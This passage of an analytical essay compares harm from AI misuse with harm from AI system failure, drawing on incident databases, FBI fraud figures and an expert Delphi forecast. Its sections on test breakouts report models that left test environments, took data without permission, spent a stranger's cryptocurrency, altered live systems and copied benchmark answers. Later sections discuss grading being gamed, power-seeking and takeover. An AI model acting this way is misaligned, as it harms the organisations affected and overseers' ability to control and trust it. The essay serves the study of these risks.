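According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that the fear was "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives toned it down for the press. Evan Hubinger, who was still leading alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him. If the warnings were mainly advertising, people at the companies should be calmer in private than in public, which is the reverse of what Coxon described. Two people can't speak for an industry, but Coxon had given up his job, so he had less reason to promote the company.

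Flattery also doesn't explain why a company would choose one risk over the other. Saying a model is too good at hacking for public use makes it sound as impressive as saying it might escape, and Anthropic said something close to the first about Mythos in April. Both suspicions are more useful for judging particular statements than for explaining the ranking. A warning that requires no sacrifice from a company deserves more doubt than a decision to stop training its best models while its competitors continue.

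## What recorded AI incidents show

Recorded incidents give some support to the public's greater fear of misuse. About half the incidents in the best-known database were deliberate, and the clearest official figure for AI-related losses, $893 million in one year, covers losses from crime. But if you weight incidents by severity, a single entry can change whether misuse or system failure ranks higher. The records also probably miss more errors than crimes.

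### How the databases work

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm, or near harm, from AI systems in use. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group reports of the same event under one number. The definition of an incident is deliberately broad, and examples include a car that kills a pedestrian and a face recognition system that gets an innocent person arrested. People who are unsure whether an event qualifies are invited to submit it anyway. By mid-November 2026, incident numbers had reached 1828.

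Comparing misuse with system failure requires sorting these incidents by cause. The usual scheme comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks named in research. According to the AI Incident Database, the scheme records who or what caused the harm (a human, an AI system or something else), whether the harm was intentional, and whether it arose before or after the system was deployed. A scam using a cloned voice would normally be classified as human, intentional and post-deployment. A hospital AI system's misreading of a scan would be classified as AI, unintentional and post-deployment.

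"Intentional" here means that the harm was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and the goal could apparently be the AI system's own. The category therefore doesn't quite match misuse, since it might include a misaligned agent's attack on a company even though no human wanted the attack.

It is also less clear than it looks who caused the harm. Of 988 coded incidents, 416 were intentional, but only 281 had a human as the main cause and 8 had some other cause. So at least 127 incidents were intentional but had an AI system as the main cause. Most of these are probably deepfakes, because under the coding scheme an AI system counts as the cause of harmful content it generates, even if a person asked for it.

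### The counts by intent

| Source | Incidents | Intentional | Unintentional |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, early coding | 100 | 4% | 72% |
| AI Incident Database, MIT scheme, July 2026 | 988 | 42% | 57% |
| MIT incident tracker, 2026 | 1,600 | About half | Not stated |
| OECD monitor, 2 December 2026 | About 19,565, including hazards | No count | No count |

In the AI Incident Database's early coding, 72 of 100 incidents were classified as accidents, 4 as deliberate or expected, and the rest as unclear. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* later used an AI model to read the reports and classify 1,600 incidents, a number the database reached around July 2026. Its overview puts the intentional share at about half.

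If the tracker's 1,600 incidents include the 988 in the row above, and all were coded the same way, roughly six in ten of the rest were intentional. That fits the MIT AI Risk Initiative's finding that the intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents, so much of the change seems to come from deepfakes.

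Whether misuse or system failure is more common depends on what counts as a system failure. Of the 988 incidents, 560 involved unintentional harm and 416 intentional harm. The same page also sorts the incidents by type, with 283 under malicious use and 261 under failures of AI safety and capability. The order reverses because many unintentional incidents fall under other types, such as discrimination (219) and false information (109). System failure is probably more common than misuse if it includes cases like a biased hiring tool, but slightly less common if it includes only breakdowns and misalignment.

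The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is much larger but can't settle the matter. It collects events automatically from the news, and users can't filter them by intent. It also includes hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm. Of 17 consecutive entries from 1 and 2 December 2026, nine were hazards, including Elon Musk's warning that AI might cause human extinction and the Greek prime minister's warning to students about deepfakes. Counting such entries would partly measure how much people talk about each danger, so it would be a poor test of whether they worry about the right one.

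### What experts name and what gets recorded

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) is evidence that not everyone overrates misuse, although the evidence on blame and memorable crimes might suggest that they do. It compares 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database with 967 risks named by researchers and with the risks developers mention in model cards, the documents they publish alongside their models. Malicious use made up over 22% of the recorded harms, 17% of the researchers' risks and 4% of the developers'.

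| Type of risk | Recorded harms | Named by researchers | Named by developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 22% | 17% | 4% |
| Misinformation | 13% | 6% | 10% |
| Privacy and security | 8% | 12% | 3% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 4% | 18% | Under 2% |

Malicious use accounted for a larger share of the recorded harm than of either expert group's attention. Developers concentrated on bias and technical failures, which together made up over 80% of the risks they mentioned but about half of the recorded harms. Misinformation here means false content that a system spreads inadvertently. Deliberate disinformation counts as malicious use, so the two rows don't overlap in the way that made the Civiqs answers hard to interpret.

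The comparison using the developers' 4% is the weaker of the two. Rao and colleagues found 64,116 model cards with a section on risks, but about 85% of those sections had nothing substantial in them, mostly because the developer hadn't filled in the template. Many of the others copied text from another card, and the percentages count every copy. A model card also describes a product's limits, so it makes sense that its author would write about wrong answers rather than fraudsters.

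The researchers' 17% is more informative, but it is a share of the risks they listed, and researchers can list many minor risks while strongly fearing one major risk. When University College London asked AI researchers what worried them most, malicious use came first. Researchers also have good reason to write about harms that haven't happened yet. Rao and colleagues regard the attention to social and economic harm as forward-looking, since such harm develops slowly and rarely becomes a news story.

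At least two groups who think about AI risk professionally don't overstate misuse relative to the incident catalogue, and may understate it. This makes a universal bias towards misuse harder to believe, unless the catalogue has the same bias. It doesn't show that the public ranks misuse and system failure correctly.

### What fraud and cyberattacks have cost

The best official figure for misuse comes from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the first edition to count AI-related complaints separately. In 2025, the FBI's internet crime complaint centre received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with reported losses of $893 million. That is about 4% of the $20.9 billion in total losses reported to the centre that year.

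Investment scams accounted for most of the AI-related losses, at $632 million. In these scams, criminals use AI to hold thousands of conversations at once or to fake a celebrity's endorsement. Victims of "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a loved one in trouble, lost about $5 million. Voice cloning is probably the best-known AI crime, but it accounts for a small share of the losses in these figures.

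The reported total may be too low, because the FBI thinks victims often don't notice AI's part in the crime. But it could also be too high, because it includes the full loss from every complaint that mentioned AI, even when the scam would have worked without it. AI doesn't clearly make each fraud more expensive. The average loss was about $145,000 for investment scam complaints that mentioned AI, compared with $118,500 for all investment scam complaints. For romance scams, however, the average loss was about a quarter lower in complaints that mentioned AI than in romance scam complaints generally.

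The damage from cyberattacks is harder to measure in dollars. The FBI recorded no losses from AI-related ransomware, but it warns that its ransomware figures usually leave out lost business and repairs. The OECD monitor's entries for early December describe an AI-assisted attack on Canadian government networks that affected 4,600 people and organisations and temporarily shut down some public services. The entries also describe an attack, probably AI-assisted, that disrupted British welfare and pension services. AI wrote these summaries from news reports, so the details need checking, but a table of fraud losses would capture little of the damage from such attacks.

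State-linked attacks mostly become public when a developer reports them. In November 2025, Anthropic said that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. The company didn't estimate the financial damage, and the cost of espionage may be impossible to calculate.

*AI Hacking Incidents*, a website that collects published reports, lists 289 cyberattacks since 2023 in which attackers used AI or credibly seem to have done so. There were 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. AI carried out at least part of the attack itself in 79 of the 2026 cases, up from 13 in 2025. The site considers AI use confirmed in about half of the 289, based on evidence such as records from the company that made the model. Better reporting probably doesn't explain all of such a steep rise, but the site cautions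 that it counts reports, not attacks.

### Deaths and losses from errors

There doesn't seem to be an official total for harm from AI errors to compare with the FBI's, only individual cases, many of them disputed. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists new entries for May to July 2026, including a surgical navigation system that allegedly contributed to a patient's stroke, and a fatal crash into a Texas home after which the driver reportedly said that a driver-assistance mode was on. It also includes Google's earthquake alerts for Android phones, which reportedly underestimated the Kahramanmaraş earthquake of February 2023 and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. The earthquake killed tens of thousands in Turkey and Syria, and nobody knows how many of them would have lived if their phones had warned them.

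Another entry concerns an American strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026, which reportedly involved an AI targeting system. If the system picked the wrong building, that would be an accident during a deliberate use of force, and possibly the deadliest error on the list. But the entry describes both the system's use of AI and its part in the strike only as reported, so either could be wrong.

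Misuse has been linked to deaths too. The same list includes an allegation that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan a mass shooting at Florida State University, and a report that an attacker used it to plan a school stabbing in Finland that injured three pupils. It is hard to know what the chatbot added, since people planned such attacks long before chatbots existed. It is also hard to know what role chatbots played in suicides that followed long conversations with them. Those would be system failures if the chatbot made matters worse.

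### Models that broke out of their tests

The most discussed system failures of 2026 are cases where a developer's own model reached real systems during training or testing. The known damage from these cases is small compared with the damage fraud causes in a year.

OpenAI has published the longest list of incidents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counts 19 between January and 6 October, mostly from May and June. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In another, a model paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency. In a third, a model changed an organisation's live systems when it was supposed to look up public data. OpenAI rated two of the four newest cases "critical", and Forlini describes all 19 as misalignment.

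Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic looked for such cases after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Forkast reports that the first review found three incidents across six of 141,006 test runs, or about one run in 23,500. By September the number of incidents had risen to four. The rate is only partly reassuring. Even a badly aligned model can't reach a real system from a properly closed test, so the rate doesn't show how often a model would attack one if it had the chance.

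Anthropic, which now classifies its incidents as misalignment, has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. This should make its findings more credible than a company's judgement of its own product.

The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) also mentions a breach involving a Meta model, and Google has confirmed a similar case. The incident involving Moonshot's Kimi K3 was milder. The model left its test environment and copied the answers from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. 每日经济新闻's *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026), an article in a Chinese business newspaper, reports that the model attacked nobody. The firm that ran the test blamed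 weak safeguards in the model, the UK's AI Security Institute blamed the firm's test setup, and Moonshot declined to comment.

The firm's test setup and the model's behavior could both explain the incident, since the firm had left GitHub reachable and the model used it to cheat. A better test environment would have prevented the incident, but it would also have hidden the model's willingness to cheat.

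None of these cases is publicly known to have injured anyone. They matter mainly as evidence of what a more capable model might do. Weighting them by the damage so far would make them count for almost nothing, while counting every incident equally would treat the theft of a stranger's cryptocurrency as being as serious as a fatal crash.

### How severity changes the order

Atherton's 148 new incidents include 27 of fraud and 18 involving machines in the physical world, such as robotaxis and delivery robots. One way to weight these incidents by severity is to assume that each cost $100,000 unless there is a reason to think otherwise, and to value a death at $13 million, roughly the figure the US Department of Transportation uses to evaluate safety rules.

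| What counts | Fraud | Physical systems | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of incidents | 27 | 18 | Misuse |
| Cost, with one death in the Texas crash | $2.7 million | $14.7 million | System failure |
| Cost, adding a $75 million scam platform | $77.6 million | $14.7 million | Misuse |
| Cost, adding five deaths from missed earthquake warnings | $77.6 million | $79.6 million | System failure |

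The second row is based on the assumption that the driver-assistance system caused the crash. The third takes account of an entry about a supposedly AI-powered platform used by scam networks, which had reported proceeds of $75 million. The last row includes an invented figure of five deaths that working Android alerts would have prevented. With four deaths, misuse would still be ahead.

The order changes three times, and each change depends on one incident. This is typical when a few events cause most of the harm, so the number of incidents is a poor guide to total harm, and a past total may be a poor guide to next year's. The weights also leave out anything that is hard to price, such as the humiliation of a teenager whose classmates share a fake nude picture of her.

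The MIT AI Risk Initiative rates the severity of incidents in 13 categories of harm, which avoids converting everything into money. But the ratings depend on the same public reports, so they can't make up for a report that leaves out how many people an error hurt.

### What the records miss

Incident records probably make AI accidents look rarer, compared with crimes, than they are. Fraud victims have a reason to complain, and the FBI receives almost 3,000 complaints a day, but people may not notice an AI error. Atherton's list includes an allegation that one company's hiring tools secretly scored applicants, and people can't report errors in scores they don't know they have. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?*, a study of 202 privacy and ethical incidents, found too little reporting by both developers and users.

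Some errors are easy to see. People film a robotaxi that stops on a tramline, and judges often check whether the cases in a lawyer's brief exist. The 148 incidents include 19 failures in legal, official and journalistic documents, many of them invented quotations and citations. Errors in hospitals and offices are more likely to go unrecorded because fewer outsiders see them.

Editors also affect what the database contains. One editor, Daniel Atherton, is credited with 902 new incidents, far more than any other contributor. He says reports of fake videos around an election in Kosovo led him to search older local coverage for similar cases. At least 15 of the 148 incidents are from Kosovo, a country of under two million people, and nearly all of them are political fakes.

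This one search visibly shifts the balance between misuse and system failure. If fraud, political manipulation, sexual imagery and other synthetic media all count as misuse, they make up 76 of the 148 incidents, or 51%. Without the Kosovo cases, the share would be 46%. Atherton warns readers not to treat his groups as measures of how often each harm occurs, and these cases show why. Collecting them still improved the database, since the international press had largely ignored them.

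Companies have even more control over what the public learns about their models. OpenAI learned of three of the four incidents it disclosed in October only two or three months after they happened. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relays an Axios report that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of episodes, most of them not known to have caused harm. Many may be trivial, such as a model looking at a page it shouldn't have. But if only one in a hundred were as serious as the published cases, there would be hundreds of serious incidents instead of a few dozen.

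Disclosure can also mislead in the other direction. OpenAI looks worse than a competitor that publishes nothing, and a company that never searches its logs won't find incidents to report. The break-ins may also get more attention than equally damaging mistakes by ordinary business software, because a machine attacking a company makes a better story.

The counts by intent include few of these cases so far. Atherton's list stops at incident 1618, and he left several reports about agents from late July for the next list. Only 22 of the 988 incidents coded under the MIT scheme arose before deployment. That made sense when an unreleased model could do little outside its developer's computers. Now it means the July figures mostly describe harm from released products and leave out the system failures that alarmed Congress.

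The record contains no catastrophe, which is its largest gap. Of the 283 incidents of malicious use, 277 were fraud, manipulation, disinformation or surveillance, and the other six fell under cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. Of the 261 failures of safety and capability, 253 were systems that didn't work well enough. At most eight involved an AI system pursuing its own goals, and some of those may have concerned other problems, such as a lack of transparency. The record therefore lets us compare everyday fraud with everyday malfunctions, but the Quinnipiac question was about harm to humanity.

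The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence about which kind is more likely. Suppose that misuse had a 1% chance of causing one each year and system failure had a 10% chance. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90% for misuse and about 35% for system failure, so a tenfold difference in risk could easily have gone unnoticed. The relevant period is also much shorter than ten years, because most of the incidents in the database involve systems that could neither help design a pathogen nor break into a company unaided.

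## Whether the ranking matches expected harm

There has been no AI catastrophe, so comparisons of the worst dangers rely on forecasts, which support the public's ranking only weakly. One expert panel thought AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks slightly more likely to cause a catastrophe than misalignment, but the gap is well within the margin of error. Even if misalignment is less likely to cause a catastrophe, its expected harm could be higher because the catastrophes it caused could be worse.

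### The Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues questioned the panel about 24 AI risks using the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's answers in between. The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025. In October they saw how the whole panel had answered, along with anonymous explanations, and could change their ratings. They could change them again in November. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. The study came out in June 2026.

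MIT FutureTech, which ran the study with the University of Queensland, has published the wording of the main question. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years, so 20 points on "catastrophic" meant a 20% chance. They did this once assuming that nobody would add AI-specific safeguards, and again assuming that organisations and governments would make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts.

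The table shows the panel's average chance of catastrophe for four of the risks, with 95% intervals where Saeri and colleagues state them.

| Risk | What it covers | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Misuse or system failure | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Misuse | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Misalignment | System failure | About 17% | 9% |
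| False information | System failure | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

The 17% for misalignment is inferred from Saeri and colleagues' report that safeguards lowered the figure by 8 points to 9%. Because of rounding, the starting figure could be anywhere from 16% to 18%. False information counts as system failure here because the category covers only falsehoods that AI systems spread inadvertently.

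### Is a four-point gap meaningful?

The ranking probably doesn't match expected harm. Experts rated only the fields they claimed to know, so 84 rated weapons and cyberattacks and 125 rated misalignment. About as many (120) rated dangerous capabilities, and the interval for that field is 9.5 points wide. If opinions on misalignment varied by a similar amount, its interval would run from about 12% to 22%, and most of that range overlaps with the interval for weapons and cyberattacks.

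The four-point gap has a margin of error of about eight points when the two intervals are combined. Weapons and cyberattacks could be 12 points ahead, or misalignment could be four points ahead. If the two groups of experts had the same average view, a gap this large would appear about a third of the time.

This calculation treats the groups as separate, although many experts probably rated both risks. Overlap would reduce the margin of error, since people who are pessimistic about one risk are often pessimistic about the other. But even if all 84 weapons experts also rated misalignment, the gap would be statistically significant only if the correlation between their two answers were above 0.9.

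The intervals also leave out the largest source of uncertainty, which is whether the experts are right, because they show only how much the average might change with another group of similar experts. Saeri and colleagues warn that people may be especially worried about their own field, so part of the gap could exist because security specialists and misalignment specialists exaggerate by different amounts.

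Another question avoids that problem because every expert could choose from all 24 risks. When asked for their top three concerns, just over a quarter of the experts (26.8%) chose weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk. Disinformation and influence campaigns, another form of misuse, came third with 22.1%. Misalignment wasn't in the top five, so at most 21.6% chose it. Misuse leads more clearly here than in the probabilities, but this question measures concern, as the public polls do.

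The category of dangerous capabilities makes the comparison even harder, because it covers both misuse and system failure. An expert who feared that an AI system would attack power grids by itself could reasonably have counted that risk under dangerous capabilities, misalignment or both.

The categories overlap, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), so adding up the figures wouldn't help. To compare misuse with system failure properly, someone would have to ask the experts how much of the 21.5% they attribute to each.

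The panel's answers are also a year old. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported them a week after news that an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, but the panel's last round had ended eight months earlier. The break-ins might have raised the experts' estimates for misalignment, and Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April might equally have raised those for cyberattacks.

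### What the experts counted as a catastrophe

The financial threshold for a catastrophe, $100 billion, was fairly low. At $13 million per death, the value used for the incident records, it is equivalent to about 7,700 deaths, or about 1/130 of the threshold of a million deaths.

Experts had to use the highest level that any type of harm reached, so a cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe, as would a pandemic that killed 50 million people. Cyberattacks often cause financial damage, so the low financial threshold may have raised the figure for misuse more than the figure for misalignment. The researchers had already raised the threshold from $10 billion, partly because existing estimates put cybercrime damage above that level.

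It is also unclear whether the losses had to come from one event or could be a running total, because the question asked how likely each level of harm was "over the next 5 years". At least one expert seems to have added up losses, because a comment on discrimination by AI systems estimated the damage in billions of dollars a year. Experts who did the same for cyberattacks could have reached $100 billion without imagining anything most people would call a catastrophe.

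Expected harm depends on severity as well as probability. If weapons and cyberattacks have a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe and misalignment has a 17% chance, their expected harm would be equal if misalignment catastrophes were about 24% worse on average (21 divided by 17 is 1.24). That difference is small on a scale where the top level runs from a $100 billion loss to human extinction. Someone who thinks that a misaligned AI system might kill everyone, while most misuse catastrophes would be expensive cyberattacks, should rank misalignment first on these figures. But misuse also includes engineered pandemics, and someone who expects those to be typical could reasonably keep misuse first.

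The study's own severity ranking doesn't establish which risks have the greatest expected harm. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* defines "expected severity" as the average of five severity levels, numbered 1 to 5 and weighted by their probabilities. Suppose one risk is certain to cause level 3 harm, which means at most 99 deaths. Another has an even chance of doing almost nothing (level 1) or killing more than a million people (level 5). Both have an expected severity of 3, but the second has at least 5,000 times as many expected deaths.

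Even within system failure, the order of risks depends on the measure. False information ranks among the top five risks by expected severity and misalignment does not, although misalignment has the higher chance of causing a catastrophe. Experts presumably thought false information would almost certainly do moderate damage, while misalignment might do very little or a great deal. Expected harm usually depends more on the chance of the worst outcomes than on the chance of moderate ones.

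### Other forecasts

Few forecasts put misuse and misalignment on the same scale. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments in which estimates of the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, far below their own panel's figures. The tournaments used a much stricter definition of catastrophe, in one case 800 million deaths instead of one million, so the gap doesn't show that either group is wrong. Those estimates also cover AI as a whole and don't separate misuse from misalignment. Research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than do superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. This is a reason to doubt how high the panel's estimates are, but it is little evidence about whether their order is right.

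The German academics surveyed by Brauner and colleagues rated both dangers, and thought criminal misuse far more likely within ten years than AI that humans can't control. But they were rating any criminal misuse, however small. The American national security practitioners gave a median estimate of a 33% chance of losing control, which is much higher than a reader of the German survey would expect, but their estimates for catastrophes don't separate misuse from system failure. So neither survey can replace the Delphi study or make its four-point gap more convincing.

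One of the most alarming recent warnings concerns misalignment. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Christiano worries that training rewards models for getting high scores instead of helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. A system that mainly pursues a high score may stop behaving well once people can no longer check its work.

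The warning doesn't rank misalignment above misuse. Christiano gave no comparable figure for misuse, and "high" could mean 10% to one listener and 60% to another. A 10% chance would be lower than the Delphi panel's average for misalignment, but a takeover would be far worse than the minimum harm the panel had to consider.

Sceptics on the panel doubted that AI systems have goals of their own. One wrote that harm would come from "human values imprinted into the model, not because AI has its own goals". Another thought no existing tool was "so advanced that they can create their own goals", except perhaps in private laboratories. If they are right, misalignment comes mostly from bad instructions and bad training data, which people can correct, and a takeover is very unlikely.

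The events of 2026 weaken this argument but don't refute it. Anthropic's models attacked real companies while pursuing a task that people had given them, so a system can do harm without inventing a goal or being conscious. But a sceptic can fairly reply that those models were trying to finish an exercise, not to gain power. Moving from cheating on a test to taking over the world requires long-term plans, resources and a way to defeat the people who notice. Christiano thinks AI systems could get that far within three years. Someone who expects it to take 30 can accept every reported incident and still rank misuse first for this decade.

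### The case for putting misuse first

One argument assumes that attackers adapt to new safeguards, whereas a fault in a machine stays the same until someone repairs it. If so, safeguards against misuse lose effectiveness faster and need more attention. One Delphi panellist expected cyberattacks to be "a permanent fixture" of AI risk.

Unlike an attacker, a system that misreads scans doesn't adapt to the fix. This contrast is weaker for misalignment, because a model penalized for visible cheating may learn to cheat less visibly. Even where the contrast holds, it doesn't quite establish that misuse should come first. If attackers get around a new filter within a month, the money spent on it achieved less than money spent on a lasting repair, so adaptation can also be a reason to spend elsewhere.

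People also argue that misuse deserves priority because it is already hurting people, while an AI takeover is hypothetical. One expert on the panel chose scams, misinformation and biased systems as top concerns and wrote that "these risks don't depend on speculative breakthroughs". But biased systems are a form of system failure, since a biased medical or court system harms people without anyone intending it. The argument from present harm supports work on everyday fraud and errors, but it gives little reason to prioritize AI-enabled bioweapons, which haven't killed anyone yet.

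A modest chance of disaster can also outweigh present harm. The FBI recorded $893 million in AI-related crime losses in 2025, or about $4.5 billion over five years at the same rate. If each death is valued at $13 million, a disaster that killed a million people would cost $13 trillion. A 1 in 2,900 chance of that disaster over five years would have the same expected cost as those losses. If the true losses were ten times higher, the break-even chance would be 1 in 290, still far below the probability the Delphi panel gave any of the risks, although the panel's threshold for harm was lower.

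These figures compare fraud with an unlikely disaster, and misuse could cause that disaster too. The better argument for acting on present harm is that people can measure it. A bank that installs a new fraud check can see within months whether customers lose less money. Nobody gets such quick feedback on a safeguard against AI takeover, so it is easier to waste money on one. Measured losses can still mislead people if harm magnification makes the deliberate ones seem larger.

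A third argument for fearing misuse more is that a company can't take back open weights, so a mistake made before release is permanent. That is a good reason to test for dangerous skills beforehand. But a misaligned model with open weights can't be recalled either, so the permanence is a reason to be careful about releasing weights, whichever danger someone fears more.

Another argument is based on the speed of AI progress. Peter Slattery, a co-author of the Delphi study, says in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that coding and hacking are among the fastest-growing AI abilities, and that most infrastructure depends on software that attackers can exploit. People who couldn't hack before may now be able to, and skilled hackers can work faster. This explains why misuse is getting worse, but it doesn't show that misuse is growing faster than system failure,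 because the same skills let a model that has escaped its test environment do more damage.

### The case for putting system failure first

One argument for fearing system failure more is that every copy of a model has the same flaws. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes earlier work that lists a single point of failure and misalignment as separate paths to catastrophe.

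The usual reply is that a developer can also repair every copy at once, as long as it notices the fault and still controls the copies. Misuse can also spread across copies, since a prompt that gets past one copy's safeguards probably works on all of them. Shared flaws therefore increase both dangers. They are a reason to rank system failure higher mainly where errors go unnoticed for a long time, as they might in medicine.

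Another argument is that system failure can cause harm without anyone intending it. A biological attack requires one of the very few people who want mass death, and that person must also have access to a capable model and be able to carry out the plan. An unsafe system can do harm in the hands of well-meaning people, who are far more common.

But misuse may need only one malicious person. If only one person in 100 million would release a deadly pathogen given the chance, that would still be about 80 people worldwide. Some would fail or get caught, but fewer would fail with better AI help. Misalignment doesn't need a malicious person, but a system must still acquire an unwanted goal, be capable enough to do serious harm and find an opportunity, and these obstacles aren't necessarily easier to overcome.

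The argument from autonomy is more persuasive. As people give AI systems longer tasks and check fewer of their actions, a rare failure has more chances to happen. Suppose an agent takes a seriously harmful action once in 100,000 tasks. A company that runs 1,000 tasks a day would expect one such action every 100 days. If it ran a million tasks a day with the same agent, it would expect ten a day.

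Developers could offset this by making agents safer. If the rate fell to one in 100 million tasks, the company would be back to one harmful action every 100 days. Autonomy also helps criminals, who can now have agents do work that used to require accomplices. But criminals are a small share of users, while almost every business has a reason to hand more work to agents. If both groups adopt agents at the same pace, there will be many more opportunities for system failure than for misuse. Whether system failure causes more harm depends on how often those opportunities lead to damage and how severe the damage is.

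The argument for a takeover has more steps. 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control*, by an organisation that gives career advice, divides it into five claims:

1. People will probably build advanced AI systems with long-term goals.
2. Such systems may seek power, because power helps with almost any goal.
3. They could succeed in disempowering humanity.
4. People might build them without enough safeguards despite the danger.
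5. Work on the problem can make progress, and too few people do it.

Developers already sell agents that make and carry out plans, which supports the first claim, although carrying out a day-long plan is very different from pursuing a goal for years. The second is the claim the sceptics on the Delphi panel would reject. One objection to the third is that people could unplug a dangerous system or keep it in a closed test environment, which would work if they noticed in time and the system had no copies elsewhere. OpenAI's September incident, in which a model in training got online through a gap in its restrictions, suggests that closed environments can fail, though people did notice and stop the run. Competition between companies supports the fourth claim, which can be true even if nobody is malicious.

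The first four claims all have to hold for a takeover to happen, so modest disagreements about each lead to a large disagreement about the overall probability. Someone who gives each claim a 90% chance, assuming the previous ones are true, ends up at about 66%, while someone who gives each 50% ends up at about 6%. Two thoughtful people can therefore disagree tenfold about the risk without either making an obvious mistake.

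Unlike the others, the fifth claim is about what extra work could achieve, not how dangerous AI is. Someone could think misuse is the greater danger and still agree with it.

### The case for putting neither first

The argument against choosing between misuse and system failure relies on two premises. The first is that both dangers depend on the same abilities, since a model that can't design a pathogen can't do so for a terrorist or on its own initiative. The second is that some safeguards, such as protecting a model's weights, reduce both risks.

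Much of the work on preventing rogue AI also helps prevent misuse. In older advice on rogue AI, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, recommends research on making models honest, making them resistant to hostile inputs, and removing unwanted capabilities. A model that resists hostile inputs is also harder for criminals to manipulate, and Moonshot tried removing capabilities to limit misuse.

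The premise about shared abilities mostly holds for catastrophes, but much less for everyday harm. A chatbot's fluency helps fraudsters, but patients are harmed when it gives them inaccurate information. Removing a model's knowledge of pathogens would not protect fraud victims or patients from these harms.

The premise about shared safeguards has exceptions too, such as customer vetting and any alignment method that makes a model more useful to criminals. Some dangers fall outside both categories. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that competition between companies or countries and trends towards market concentration may be hard to address with guardrails on models alone. A government could start with safeguards that reduce both misuse and system failure, but it would still have to decide how to divide the rest of its budget.

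### Why the larger risk need not get the next dollar

The risk management standard that Saeri and colleagues cite recommends dividing effort in proportion to expected harm. This can waste money, because an extra dollar won't necessarily reduce a larger danger more than a smaller one.

Suppose misuse carries 100 units of expected harm and system failure carries 60, and another million dollars would remove either 1% of the harm from misuse or 3% of the harm from system failure. The money would prevent 1 unit of harm if spent on misuse and 1.8 units if spent on system failure. The next million should therefore go to system failure, even though misuse is the greater danger and would get 62.5% of a budget divided in proportion to expected harm. Spending the million on misuse would be better only if it removed more than 1.8% of the harm from misuse.

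Adding projects that affect both dangers complicates the choice. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Project costing $1 million | Misuse removed | System failure removed | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching fraudsters | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Making models more reliable | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Protecting weights | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Alignment work that also helps criminals | -1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

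Protecting weights is the best project to fund overall, although it isn't the best way to reduce either misuse or system failure alone. The last project reduces system failure as much as the second does, but it makes misuse worse, so it ranks below even the fraud project. A funder who considered only one danger would misjudge both weight protection and the last project.

The best use of the next million also changes as the money is spent. If we leave out projects that affect both dangers, and each million spent on reliability removes 3% of the remaining harm from system failure, the first million removes 1.8 units but the twentieth removes only about 1.0. By then system failure is down to about 33 units, and fighting fraud becomes the better use of the next million, even though the ranking of the two dangers hasn't changed.

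Nobody has reliable versions of these percentages for real spending. The Delphi study comes closest. Its experts estimated that pragmatic safeguards would lower the chance of catastrophe by 9 percentage points for weapons and cyberattacks and by 8 for misalignment. The proportional drop was slightly larger for misalignment (about 47%, compared with 43%). But the experts didn't estimate costs, may have imagined quite different safeguards, and weren't asked how easily people could reduce each risk. Some doubted that safeguards would do much about misalignment, and one objected that "we have no unified theory" of how unwanted goals arise.

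A funder also has to consider who already pays to reduce each risk. Banks lose money and customers to fraud, so they have a reason to fight it without a grant. Developers have a similar reason to fix a chatbot that gives wrong answers. These incentives are much weaker for catastrophes, whether they come from an engineered pathogen or a misaligned system. As Saeri and colleagues point out, a developer that slows down to invest in safety puts itself at a competitive disadvantage, while society gets most of the benefit. Public money may therefore do more good against catastrophes of either kind than against everyday fraud or mistakes.
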